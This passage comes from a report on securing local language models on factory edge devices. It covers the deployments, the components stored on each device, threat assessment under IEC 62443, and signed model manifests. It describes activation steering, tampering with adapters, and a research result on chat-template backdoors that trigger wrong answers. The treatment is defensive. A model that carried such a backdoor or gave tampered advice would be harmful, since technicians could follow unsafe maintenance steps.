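# Local language models on physically accessible edge devices in industrial settings

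## Language models on factory and field hardware

A language model is a program that generates text one short piece at a time, producing each piece through a long calculation on the text so far. Most people use one through a cloud service such as ChatGPT, which runs the calculation on the provider's servers. A local language model runs on a computer that its user owns. Open-weight models make this practical because their developers publish the weights, the trained numbers that turn input into output, and anyone may download and run them.

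Manufacturers have started to put local language models on edge devices, which are computers at or near the machines they serve. On a factory floor, these might be industrial PCs in control cabinets, small circuit boards with their own graphics processors, or operator panels. They belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes. The central piece of OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves directly. In the systems that companies and researchers described in 2025 and 2026, the language model answers workers' questions about equipment or drafts PLC code for an engineer to review, but it does not replace the PLC.

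Running a language model locally keeps documents out of the cloud, but it also puts the model on a device that operators, contractors and intruders may be able to physically access.

### What plants run

Mitsubishi Electric, the Japanese maker of PLCs and other factory equipment, has published the fullest account. *Domain-Specific Language Models for Manufacturing Industry*, by its engineers Uchide, Saito and colleagues (2026), describes a model with 1.8 billion weights that answers questions about the company's automation products. The results date from 2025, when the paper first appeared in Japanese. The team started from an open base model by LLM-jp, a Japanese research group that publishes its training data as well as its models. They chose it partly because public training data should make the model's outputs easier to explain later.

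The team trained the model further in three stages. The model first trained on raw text from product manuals, which taught it the vocabulary of the field, and then on question-and-answer pairs from the company's FAQ files. The last stage needed pairs of a good answer and a worse one, but an FAQ contains only good answers. To avoid writing wrong answers by hand, the team searched the FAQ for answers that were worded like the right one but belonged to other questions, and used those as the bad examples.

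The team tested the 1.8-billion-weight model on two-choice questions about Mitsubishi Electric's products and used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to grade the replies against reference answers. It scored 77.24%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger cloud model, scored 52.03%, and random guessing would give about 50%.

A system that reliably answered 54% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 77%, so that score makes the model look much more dependable than it is. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the engineers don't mention giving it a way to look things up in the manuals. The comparison shows only that, on questions about one firm's products, a small model trained on that firm's documents beat a large one without them.

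In a separate trial, the same team ran a model with 3.7 billion weights on two small boards. On one of them, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, the model generated 22 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second and used 2.4 GB of memory. The team reported no accuracy for this larger model and no speed for the smaller one, so the 77% accuracy and the 22 tokens a second come from different models.

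*Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (Rizeakos, Paisios and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar assistant that a Greek group ran on still smaller hardware. It answers from a 187-page operator manual for a mill. The group ran it on three devices, including the RevPi Connect 5, an industrial computer that clips onto the standard rail in a control cabinet.

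| Device and its memory | Weights | Runtime (program that runs the model) | Tokens per second | Memory used | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 3.7 billion | llama.cpp | 22 | 2.4 GB | Uchide and colleagues |
| Radxa ROCK 5B, 16 GB | 3.7 billion | rkllm | 6.8 | 4.5 GB | Uchide and colleagues |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 2.77 billion | ONNX Runtime GenAI | 9.95 | 5.9 GB | Rizeakos and colleagues |
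| RevPi Connect 5, 4 GB | 2.77 billion | llama.cpp | 4.0 | 2.3 GB | Rizeakos and colleagues |
| Arduino UNO Q, 2 GB | 1.12 billion | llama.cpp | 4.5 | 0.63 GB | Rizeakos and colleagues |

Two deployments used the Jetson, and the smaller model ran at less than half the speed of the larger one. The two teams used different runtimes and settings and counted memory differently, so a figure from one deployment is a poor guide to another, even on identical hardware.

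Writing PLC code is the other common use, and it needs a bigger model. In *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and Mitsubishi Electric Europe, fine-tuned an open coding model with 16 billion weights (trained it further for the task). They ran it in about 10 GB of memory. They gave each set-up 100 programming requests and counted how many of the programs compiled, meaning that Mitsubishi's engineering software could convert them for the controller. The best set-ups also used retrieval, which fetches relevant passages from a document store and gives them to the model with the question.

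With retrieval, the fine-tuned local model had a compile rate of 86%, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in the cloud. The same local model without fine-tuning reached 25%. Retrieval in every set-up relied on a cloud-based OpenAI embedding model, so the 86% does not describe a system cut off from the internet. Without retrieval, the fine-tuned model's compile rate was 73%, which is the fairer figure for an isolated site. Compiling is also weak evidence of correctness. Expert users found that the local model's code often contained incoherent logic or misused functions even when it compiled, and Kersting and colleagues require a qualified engineer to review all of it before it reaches a machine.

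Rockwell Automation, an American company, has moved in the same direction, though with less published evidence. In November 2025, Rockwell Automation (2025) announced that it was fine-tuning NVIDIA's open nine-billion-weight Nemotron Nano model on data from its own coding assistant, for use on operator panels, appliances and air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. In October 2026 it introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, software that connects AI agents (language models that can operate other programs) to its engineering tools. According to *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026), customers will be able to use open-weight models they host themselves. The following month, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a wider choice of edge computers with NVIDIA graphics processors.

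On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a fully offline demonstration with NVIDIA. An agent built on the fine-tuned Nemotron model wrote PLC code on local hardware, working alongside Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Rockwell's programming software for its controllers. A separate NVIDIA program, OpenShell, restricted what the agent could access. *Rockwell & Nvidia unveil offline AI agents for factories* (Sugue, 2026) lists NVIDIA's RTX Spark and a Rockwell industrial PC with a graphics processor among the suitable machines.

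Rockwell and NVIDIA released no figures on code quality, safety validation, speed or uptime, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026), and nothing in the demonstration indicated that code goes to a live controller automatically. Rockwell expects to sell FactoryTalk Conductor from the first quarter of 2027, but the combined offline set-up has no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell Brings NVIDIA OpenShell Into Local Industrial AI Workflows* (2026).

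### Why the model runs on site

Nearly every account lists confidentiality first among the reasons to run language models locally. Uchide and colleagues write that plants often cannot easily send equipment manuals and incident records off site. Kersting and colleagues write that manufacturers treat control logic as a trade secret, and that neither Mitsubishi Electric nor its customers trust cloud providers with it. They cite an interview study of industrial firms in which data protection scored 8.9 out of 10 as a concern.

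Some sites also have no usable internet connection, or their operators don't want one. In November 2024, Siemens (2024) planned to sell its maintenance assistant bundled with one of its industrial PCs, which would store data locally and work without the internet. By May 2026, Siemens was running language models on factory floors through its Industrial Edge platform, according to AI Magazine (2026).

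The third reason, response time, is weaker on the smallest devices. Uchide and colleagues consider a stopped production line, where a worker needs the likely cause and the procedure at once. At 22 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes about nine seconds, which seems acceptable. But Rizeakos and colleagues found that a complete query to the mill assistant, including the manual search, took about 20 seconds on the Jetson, 77 on the RevPi and 139 on the Arduino. Over a good connection, a cloud service would probably be faster than all three. A local model has a speed advantage mainly where the board is fairly capable or the connection is bad, so a buyer who chooses local deployment for speed should measure it on the actual device.

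### What sits on the device

An assistant on an edge device consists of at least eight components, and a change to any of them can change what the worker reads on the screen or what the assistant can access.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Base weights | The trained numbers of the general-purpose model, usually a file of one to ten gigabytes |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour for one task or site |
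| Prompt template | The fixed pattern that arranges instructions, documents and the user's question into the form the model learned in training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before every question, such as "answer only from the manual" |
| Settings | Values such as the maximum answer length, the degree of randomness, and any grammar that restricts the form of the output |
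| Runtime | The program that loads the weights and generates the output, such as llama.cpp |
| Retrieved documents | The manuals, logs or code that the assistant searches, with the index that makes them searchable |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens that let the assistant reach other systems |

For the mill assistant, Rizeakos and colleagues cut the manual into 1,460 overlapping pieces of 100 tokens each and indexed them. When a worker asks a question, the model first chooses a tool, either a search of the manual or a camera program that counts people. A grammar in the settings forces this choice into a fixed format that the software can read. For a manual question, the search returns the four closest pieces, the prompt template places them beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A damaged index would spoil the answer even if the model's weights were intact,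 because the model cannot correct a search that returns the wrong pieces.

For a coding assistant, the document store can amount to a description of the whole plant. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, loaded theirs with the list of every input and output signal, the controller's label table, the layout of its hardware modules and the programs already in use. They still had to explain to the model in words where the parts magazines stood, which sensors showed that they were loaded and which way the conveyor ran. Their assistant chats, writes code, compiles it and deploys it to the controller, and the engineer starts each step that has an effect. Deployment requires a connection to the PLC, so any credentials for that connection also belong on the list.

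### How weights and activations produce text

The runtime begins by splitting the input into tokens and replacing each token with a list of numbers, a vector, which might be 2,048 numbers long. The vectors then pass through the model's layers in order. Inside a layer the runtime multiplies each vector by large tables of weights, called matrices, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the vector. The basic operation is ordinary matrix multiplication. For an input vector x and a weight matrix W, each output number is

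y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

so every weight says how strongly one input number should count towards one output number. The intermediate numbers that flow through the layers are the activations.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary. The runtime converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

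Here T is the temperature, one of the settings in the table above. At a low temperature the runtime picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, and at a high one it picks other tokens more often. It then appends the token to the text and runs through the layers again to generate the next one. A Jetson that generates 22 tokens a second runs through the layers 22 times a second.

The device stores a model's weights in a file, and the runtime copies them into memory. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations exist only in memory while the model runs, and they differ with every input. This creates a security risk, because anyone who can alter activations can change the model's output while the files on disk remain as the owner approved them. Researchers call altering activations in this way steering.

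### Fitting the model into a small device

Developers normally train and publish weights at 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer. For the model in Mitsubishi Electric's device trial the arithmetic runs:

- at 32 bits: 3.7 billion × 32 = 118.4 billion bits, or 14.8 GB
- at 4 bits: 3.7 billion × 4 = 14.8 billion bits, or 1.85 GB

The trial needed special software because Uchide and colleagues found that ordinary methods required 14.9 GB, nearly twice what the Jetson has. They do not give the final number of bits per weight, but the 2.4 GB they measured is consistent with 4-bit weights plus about half a gigabyte for activations and the program itself. In its earlier announcement of the work, Mitsubishi Electric (2025) named quantization as an example of the compression it had applied.

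Quantization rounds a model's weights. The software chooses a scale s for each small block of weights and replaces each weight w with a whole number q such that w ≈ s × q. Four bits allow sixteen values of q, for example −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.073 becomes q = 4, which the runtime converts back to 0.08. These rounding errors usually do little harm to the model's answers, though the damage varies with the model and the method.

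A model can use more bits per weight than a label such as "4-bit" suggests. The 2.77-billion-weight model that Rizeakos and colleagues exported in a 4-bit format takes up 1.85 GB, or about 5.3 bits per weight, because the format keeps some matrices at higher precision and also stores scaling factors. An engineer who estimates a file's size from its label should allow for this kind of gap before suspecting tampering.

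### Adapters

Retraining all the weights of a model for every machine or customer would be slow and would produce a full-sized file each time. The usual alternative is an adapter of the LoRA type (short for low-rank adaptation). Training leaves the base weights W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction to W:

W' = W + BA

Many implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling number. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 16, B is 2,048 by 16 and A is 16 by 2,048, so together they hold 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. Their product BA is a full 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, so the small file holding A and B can change every number in the original matrix. The rank limits how varied these changes can be, but not how large.

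Training an adapter takes little compute. Rizeakos and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on 686 questions and answers from the mill manual, and each run took about 12 minutes on part of one graphics processor. They had first shrunk their model to fit the devices, which left its answer quality 13.7% below the original's. The adapter narrowed the gap to 4.6%.

A developer can deploy a LoRA adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it into the base model, computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary weight file, so that the device holds no separate adapter. Rizeakos and colleagues did this before quantizing. The second is to have the runtime load both files and apply the correction during inference. This lets one base model serve several tasks, but it leaves a small, easily replaced file on the device that controls much of the model's behaviour. The choice of runtime affects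 which method a plant will encounter. Uchide and colleagues chose llama.cpp for the Jetson partly because it is easy to adopt, and they say that runtimes of its kind support LoRA flexibly. Mitsubishi Electric plans to move to runtimes that automatically generate code for each device, where LoRA support is still limited, and to help extend that support.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Most protections for model files rely on a few standard tools, including hashes. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

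A file's approver creates a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A device that runs an encrypted model must at some point hold both the key and the readable weights, so a stranger who can open the device may be able to extract them.

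## Deciding what needs protecting and from whom

No plant can protect every part of an edge device from everyone who might touch it, so security work starts with a threat assessment, a written judgement of what on the device matters, who could reach it and what harm could follow. Assessing one device first keeps the answers specific, and most of them will apply to identical devices elsewhere on the site.

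### Ranking access

Five degrees of access cover most of the people around an industrial PC.

| Access | Who is likely to have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Using the screen | Operators, and anyone who finds the device unlocked | Asking questions, reading answers, and typing text meant to mislead the model or draw out its instructions |
| A local account | Maintenance staff, contractors | Reading or changing whatever files the account's permissions cover, perhaps including documents, prompts and the adapter |
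| Administrator rights | Plant IT staff, the firm that installed the device, an intruder who has taken over their account | Replacing any program or model file, reading memory, altering activations while the model runs, editing logs |
| An opened case | Repair contractors, an intruder on site | Reaching the storage and the test connectors without logging in |
| Possession for days | A thief, a carrier, a repair shop, the buyer of a discarded PC | Everything an opened case allows, with laboratory equipment and nobody watching |

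The table is ordered roughly by how exposed the device is, and a person lower in it cannot always do more than one higher up. A plant that defends only against theft can remain exposed to its own IT contractor. Full-disk encryption, for example, may leave a thief with an unreadable drive, but it does not protect the files from an administrator, because the running system has already decrypted them.

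Job titles are also a poor guide to access. A contractor who is alone with the key to a control cabinet has opened-case access throughout the visit. People can also get physical access to a device before it reaches the plant. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a white paper from a programme that certifies industrial products, warns that someone could exploit a device's test connectors anywhere between the manufacturer and the final site.

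### What insiders and intruders have done

Court cases provide most of the public evidence about insiders. In one, a hacker persuaded an employee of an Antwerp container terminal to plug a USB stick into a work computer. The employee needed access to the computer's USB port but no special rights. Malware on the stick gave the hacker remote access to the systems that manage containers, gates and staff entry, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The malware stayed active for months and repeatedly tried to gain more access, according to Port Technology's *Dutch court jails hacker over port cocaine smuggling*. In January 2026 an appeal court in Amsterdam sentenced the hacker to seven years in prison.

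People with more access have needed no outside help. *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine* (Cluley, 2025) describes a technical manager at a Dutch wind farm operator who connected three cryptocurrency mining rigs and two network nodes at two of its sites. He received 120 hours of community service. In the United States, a former infrastructure engineer at an industrial company deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. He pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2026, *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes*) and was sentenced to 32 months in prison (Townsend, 2026, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*). That attack hit the office network, but in an older case a former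 administrator hacked the control systems of the paper factory that had employed him (Information Security Buzz, 2017, *Systems Admin Jailed After Hacking Ex-Employer*).

In a French investigation, police detained two crew members of a passenger ferry in December 2025 over software that could have given someone remote control of the ship's computers. They released one without charge, and no court has yet tested the preliminary charges against the other (Associated Press, *France probes 'foreign interference' after remote control malware found on passenger ferry*, 2025). In the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Talia relayed a French report that agents had found the two with a device carrying the malware.

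Outsiders are also a threat. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-assisted tools against Siemens PLCs in water, energy and manufacturing (Betz, 2026, *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure*). In October, an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, according to *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026).

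None of these reports describes tampering with a local language model. This may be because the technology is new, or because tampering went unnoticed. An altered model can still give mostly sensible answers, and a plant that keeps no record of its approved files has nothing to compare the current files with. Criminal cases also need a suspect, which favours attacks that leave an obvious trail, such as locked accounts or a ransom note. The lack of reports therefore can't be used to estimate how often tampering happens. The cases do indicate that people with legitimate access to industrial sites have misused it, and that accounts and remote access were frequent targets. A plant has to protect accounts and remote access whether or not it runs a language model.

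### Attacker levels in IEC 62443

The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly develop IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers buying plant equipment will often see it expressed as a "security level" from 1 to 4. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA, explains that the levels rise with the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Part 4-2 of the series sets technical requirements for individual components at each level.

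Two publications go further and name typical attackers: OT Security Notes (2026), a set of practical notes on the standard, and *IEC 62443 Standard*, a product page from the French equipment maker Schneider Electric.

| Level | Attacker, as ISA defines it | Component requirements, as ISASecure counts them | Typical attackers in OT Security Notes | Typical attackers for Schneider Electric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
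| SL1 | Casual or coincidental violation | 50 | People who make mistakes | People who make mistakes |
| SL2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | 93 | Unskilled hackers, disgruntled employees | Cybercriminals, lone hackers |
| SL3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, control-system skills, moderate motivation | 116 | Hacktivists, organised crime | Hacktivists, terrorists |
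| SL4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, control-system skills, high motivation | 122 | Nation-states | Nation-states |

The last two columns are differing interpretations. One puts organised crime at SL3, while the other puts cybercrime at SL2 and does not include disgruntled employees.

The SL definitions don't cover access, which makes insiders hard to place. A maintenance contractor has control-system skills, an SL3 trait, but few resources and probably little motive, which are SL2 traits. The contractor may also hold the cabinet key. A nation-state's hackers may have every SL4 trait but no way into the building. An assessor should therefore record access and attacker level separately for each person or group, because one can't be inferred from the other.

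The levels remain useful for buying hardware. SL1 does not address deliberate attacks at all, and ISASecure recommends SL2 as the minimum. As a certification programme it has an interest in that advice, but the SL2 requirements match the needs of a reachable device closely:

- Each person has an individual account. SL1 permits one shared account per role, so the logs may not show who did what.
- The device checks that software, updates and start-up code come from the supplier, and it protects its logs from alteration.
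- The device guards its test connectors against unauthorised use, and it resists and detects physical tampering.
- The owner can erase confidential information when the device leaves service.

Fewer than 93 requirements apply to one product, because the total includes separate versions of some requirements for embedded, host and network devices. An industrial PC would normally be a host device.

SL2 hardware for AI is already on sale. *Why Security Level 2 of Industrial Control System Components?* (Staggs, 2024) lists an industrial edge AI server from Eurotech, running Ubuntu Linux 22.04, that gained Level 2 certification in February 2024. Such a certificate does not cover a language model that the plant installs afterwards.

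ISAGCA also distinguishes the security level a product can reach (its capability), the level a plant needs (its target) and the level the finished installation achieves. An installation with an SL2-capable device does not achieve SL2 if all the users log in with the same password and it is written down in plain view.

### What is secret when the base model is public

The weights of a cloud company's own model are among its most valuable secrets. In a plant that runs an open-weight model, the secrets are whatever the plant or its supplier added, since a thief could download the base weights.

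| Component | Is it secret? | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | No | Alter any answer |
| Adapter | As secret as the data that trained it | Alter any answer, through a much smaller file |
| Prompt template | Rarely | Degrade answers or blur instructions with user text |
| System prompt | Sometimes, if it describes the site | Remove restrictions or add false instructions |
| Settings | Rarely | Cut answers short or make them erratic |
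| Runtime | No, if it is open source | Alter any answer and reach other files |
| Retrieved documents | Often the most sensitive files on the device | Put false facts in front of the model |
| Credentials | Always | Cut the assistant off, or connect it to the wrong system |

The middle column varies a great deal, while the right-hand column hardly varies. Someone who swaps the public base weights for altered ones steals nothing, but any technician who then asks the model a question may get a wrong answer. Because the weights are public, an attacker can study the exact model the plant runs without visiting, and the plant can check its copy against a fresh one from the publisher.

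An adapter's value to a thief depends on its training data. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks*, Dana Neustadter of Synopsys, a chip-design company that sells security products, says specialised models are very expensive because of the work on their data sets. The computing can be cheap by comparison, as it was for the mill assistant. An adapter trained on an operator manual, like the mill assistant's, gives very little to a competitor who owns the manual, but one trained on ten years of a plant's fault records could reveal a good deal about how the plant runs. Until tests show otherwise, it is safest to keep an adapter as confidential as the records used to train it.

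A model with a merged adapter still needs protecting, even though it consists mostly of public information, because comparing it with the published base model reveals the changes made by private training. A supplier's fine-tuned model raises the same issue, and the purchase contract may require the plant to protect the whole file even though the base model is free.

In the same article, Ram Natarajan of the chip company SiMa says that protecting weights and data adds cost, uses more power and reduces performance. On a small board that already responds slowly, it is better to encrypt the adapter, documents and credentials than two gigabytes of publicly available weights.

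IEC 62443 allows for this split. Each zone, or group of assets with common security needs, has seven security levels, one each for identification, use control, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability. The IEC gives (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) as an example, and notes that confidentiality can drop to SL1 or to nothing where it is not an objective. A device that holds only public weights and manuals, and no credentials, could have a high level for integrity and almost none for confidentiality.

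### The Canadian guidance on edge AI

On 15 July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government body, issued guidance for organisations that run AI at the network edge. The guidance is meant for the IT and OT security staff who look after edge devices, and it groups their work under three "pillars".

"Protecting against adversarial use of AI" is mostly about detection. The Centre advises organisations to learn how each kind of device normally behaves, log firmware and model hashes alongside ordinary security events, and keep local protections working when the connection drops. Its shorter advice for small firms still includes alerts when a version or hash changes.

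"Protecting AI systems" covers the device and its files. An organisation should keep an inventory, vet outside models before using them, sign models and configuration files, and give each AI system its own identity with no more access than it needs. For lost or stolen devices, the Centre recommends remote wiping and immediate withdrawal of access. A PC stolen from an isolated site may never receive the wipe command, because it has to come back online first. The plant can withdraw access on its own systems even if the device stays offline.

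"Protecting users and business processes" deals with safety and human control. Staff should find every point where AI interacts with physical equipment, work out the worst that could happen there, and confirm that there is a safe fallback that does not depend on the AI. The Centre also refers readers to separate principles for AI in OT published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The Centre asks organisations to place each system in one of three risk tiers: safety-critical, business-critical or operational. It doesn't define the tiers, but it tells organisations to record what could happen if the system fails, whether it affects a physical process and whether manual control exists. The tiers are based on consequences, whereas the IEC levels are based on attackers. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, from an engineering reference site, criticises attacker-based levels as hard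 to compare with the other risks a company pays to reduce, and says that many corporations define their levels by consequence instead. Because consequences depend heavily on use, NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study that Google commissioned, contrasts an office assistant with AI in safety-critical industries.

The guidance ends with the "1 device" exercise. An organisation picks one representative or high-impact device and answers four questions:

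1. What decisions does the device make on its own?
2. What inputs influence those decisions?
3. What happens if the device fails or someone compromises it?
4. What fallback exists if the AI stops working or nobody can trust it any more?

Weak inputs call for better integrity controls and monitoring. Severe consequences with a weak fallback call for safety mechanisms, network separation and human override.

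The exercise is short enough that people may do it, but a plant with a language model has to fill some gaps. The Centre gives example systems for ten kinds of organisation, and none of the systems is a language model. The manufacturing example is a robotic assembly line. The Centre names malicious inputs and manipulated outputs as the threats particular to small language models. It does not rank people by their access to the device, but an assessor can add that ranking when answering the questions about inputs and compromise.

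### The exercise on an invented plant

The plant and figures in this example are invented. The plant has 40 identical industrial PCs beside its machines. Each holds a 2 GB open-weight model, a 50 MB adapter trained on the plant's repair records, and a searchable copy of the manuals. Maintenance staff share one account, where they type in a fault and read the advice. A server in the office sends new adapters and manuals to every PC. None of the PCs is connected to a PLC.

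The assistant makes no decision that moves a machine, but it determines which manual passages a technician sees, which cause comes first in the list and whether the answer includes a precaution. A technician under pressure to restart a line may follow the first suggestion, so in practice the assistant can influence several decisions that move a machine.

The model's answer depends on the technician's question, the manual passages, the system prompt, the adapter and the base weights. Operators can influence only the question. Anyone with the shared account may be able to change the rest on one PC, depending on its file permissions. An administrator of the office server can change the adapter and the manuals on all 40 PCs.

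Theft and tampering spread differently through the fleet. The 40 PCs hold 40 × 2.05 GB = 82 GB of model files, but the private part is the same 50 MB forty times over. One stolen PC therefore gives away the adapter for the whole plant, and with it any password that the PCs share. If each PC had a 1% chance of disappearing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one would be

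1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Tampering with one PC, by contrast, harms only the crews who use it. Tampering with the server harms everyone. For secrecy, then, the plant depends on its least guarded PC, and for integrity it should start with the server.

If the assistant stops working, staff go back to the manuals and lose some time. The worst outcome comes from advice that looks normal but omits a step, such as cutting the power and releasing the pressure before someone reaches into a machine. The plant's written isolation procedure is a sound fallback if a copy exists somewhere other than the 40 PCs. But staff would turn to it only if they had a reason to distrust the assistant, and in this plant they would have none, because nobody compares the files on the PCs with an approved copy.

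The assistant belongs in the safety-critical tier if technicians may take isolation steps from it. The business-critical tier is defensible if they must take those steps from the written procedure and supervisors enforce that rule.

A reasonable set of IEC 62443 targets for the zone would be (2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1). Integrity gets a 3 because the plant's technicians and contractors have control-system skills. Confidentiality gets a 2 because of the repair records, and because the standard requires the ability to erase a device before disposal only at SL2 and above. Availability can stay at 1 as long as the manuals exist elsewhere. The shared account makes the plant miss its identification target from the first day, whatever hardware it bought. Replacing that account with individual ones costs little. Without individual accounts, the plant could find an altered adapter on a PC and not know who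 put it there.

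## Checking that the approved model is the one that loads

In the invented plant, nobody compared the files on the 40 PCs with an approved copy. Integrity checking automates that comparison. The plant lists every file that affects the model's output, records a hash of each, and signs the list. Each PC then checks its files against the list before it loads the model. If anything differs, the PC either blocks the model from loading or switches to another approved copy.

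### Making the manifest

Engineers call the signed list a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest for all of a model's files instead of signing each file separately. With separate signatures, a device could end up with this year's weights and last year's settings, and every signature would still be valid.

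For the invented plant, the manifest would have these entries:

| Entry | What the plant hashes | When it normally changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The 2 GB model file, with everything stored inside it | When the plant adopts a new model |
| Adapter | The 50 MB file | After retraining |
| Prompt template and system prompt | The exact text that the runtime uses | Rarely |
| Settings | The configuration file and the command that starts the runtime | Rarely |
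| Runtime | The program and the libraries it loads | With each security update |
| Manuals | Every document, and the search index built from them | Perhaps every week |

The manifest leaves out credentials because they change on their own schedule, and because anyone who can read the manifest could test guesses at a short password against its hash.

The template is the entry that people are most likely to overlook. GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp uses, stores the template alongside the weights, and the runtime executes the template as a small program on every question. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested GGUF models in which only the template had been altered. Across 18 models and four runtimes, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on questions that contained a chosen trigger, with no measurable loss on ordinary questions.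 A technician who asked a few trial questions would almost certainly have missed the change.

The researchers also uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Its security scans raised no warning, since they look for malware and unsafe file formats and the altered template was neither.

An engineer can read a template, unlike weights. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it line by line with the one the model's developer published, though they expect many false alarms because companies often customise their templates for good reasons. A plant can avoid most of these by having someone read the differences once, recording the hash of its own approved version, and treating any later change as suspicious.

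Settings need the same care because a small edit can do a lot of harm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of someone raising a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch while changing nothing else in the system.

The runtime belongs in the manifest because a model file that is harmless in one version of the runtime can be dangerous in another. In 2024 a researcher reported that a template inside a model file could run code through llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The developers fixed this in version 0.2.72. A plant that checked only its model files would not notice if someone reinstalled an older version of the package.

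A manifest also needs a trustworthy starting point, which can be hard to find for small devices. According to Fogel and colleagues, people rely heavily on community members, not the original developers, for the quantized GGUF files they run, so the original developer may not have published a hash for the file a plant downloads. Familiar account names can also be misleading. In a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, security engineer Mihai Maruseac describes several Hugging Face accounts that offer Meta's Llama models. Only one belongs to Meta, and security researchers run others to demonstrate the problem. It is safer for a plant to download the full-precision weights from the developer, check them, and quantize them itself.

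### Signing the manifest

Without a signature, someone who changes a file can change its hash in the manifest too. The most developed standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the hash of every file in the model's folder and one digital signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the model's files, and it works with any model format.

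OMS allows several kinds of key. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes, so the signer has no long-lived private key to lose. Signing this way requires a connection to the service, but Sigstore says users can verify signatures offline. A plant with an isolated network can run its own Sigstore service or use ordinary keys. Since version 1.1, the signing tool has also supported keys held on a hardware token.

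The standard is used mostly where models are published. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, signs models on upload and verifies them on its own servers. As of July 2026, OpenSSF still hoped that frameworks such as PyTorch would verify a model before loading it, and that tools such as Ollama, which download models automatically, would adopt signing. A plant that wants the device to verify its model therefore has to add that check itself.

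Each signature file currently carries a single signed statement. OpenSSF also planned a version 2 that would hold several statements in one file, including a statement that one model is a quantized copy of another. This would help with the GGUF problem by letting a plant trace a quantized file back to the developer's original.

A valid signature is not evidence that a model behaves well. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and Maruseac adds that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. If the plant signs a backdoored adapter, all 40 PCs will load it and report that the check passed. Someone has to test an adapter's behaviour before the plant signs it.

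Anyone with signing rights can pass every check. If the invented plant's office server automatically signs the adapters and manuals it sends out, its administrator can change every assistant in the plant and the PCs will accept the changes. The signing key should be on a hardware token that the server's administrator does not hold.

Sigstore partly addresses the risk of rogue signers by recording each signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this helps a company notice when an insider signs a model in its name. Somebody has to read the log for this to work. A plant that signs with its own keys could instead require signatures from two people. OMS keeps signatures in separate files, so the loader, the program that checks and starts the model, could require both.

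### Verifying before the model loads

CoSAI advises users to verify a model as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before it goes from disk into memory. On one of the plant's PCs the loader would work in this order:

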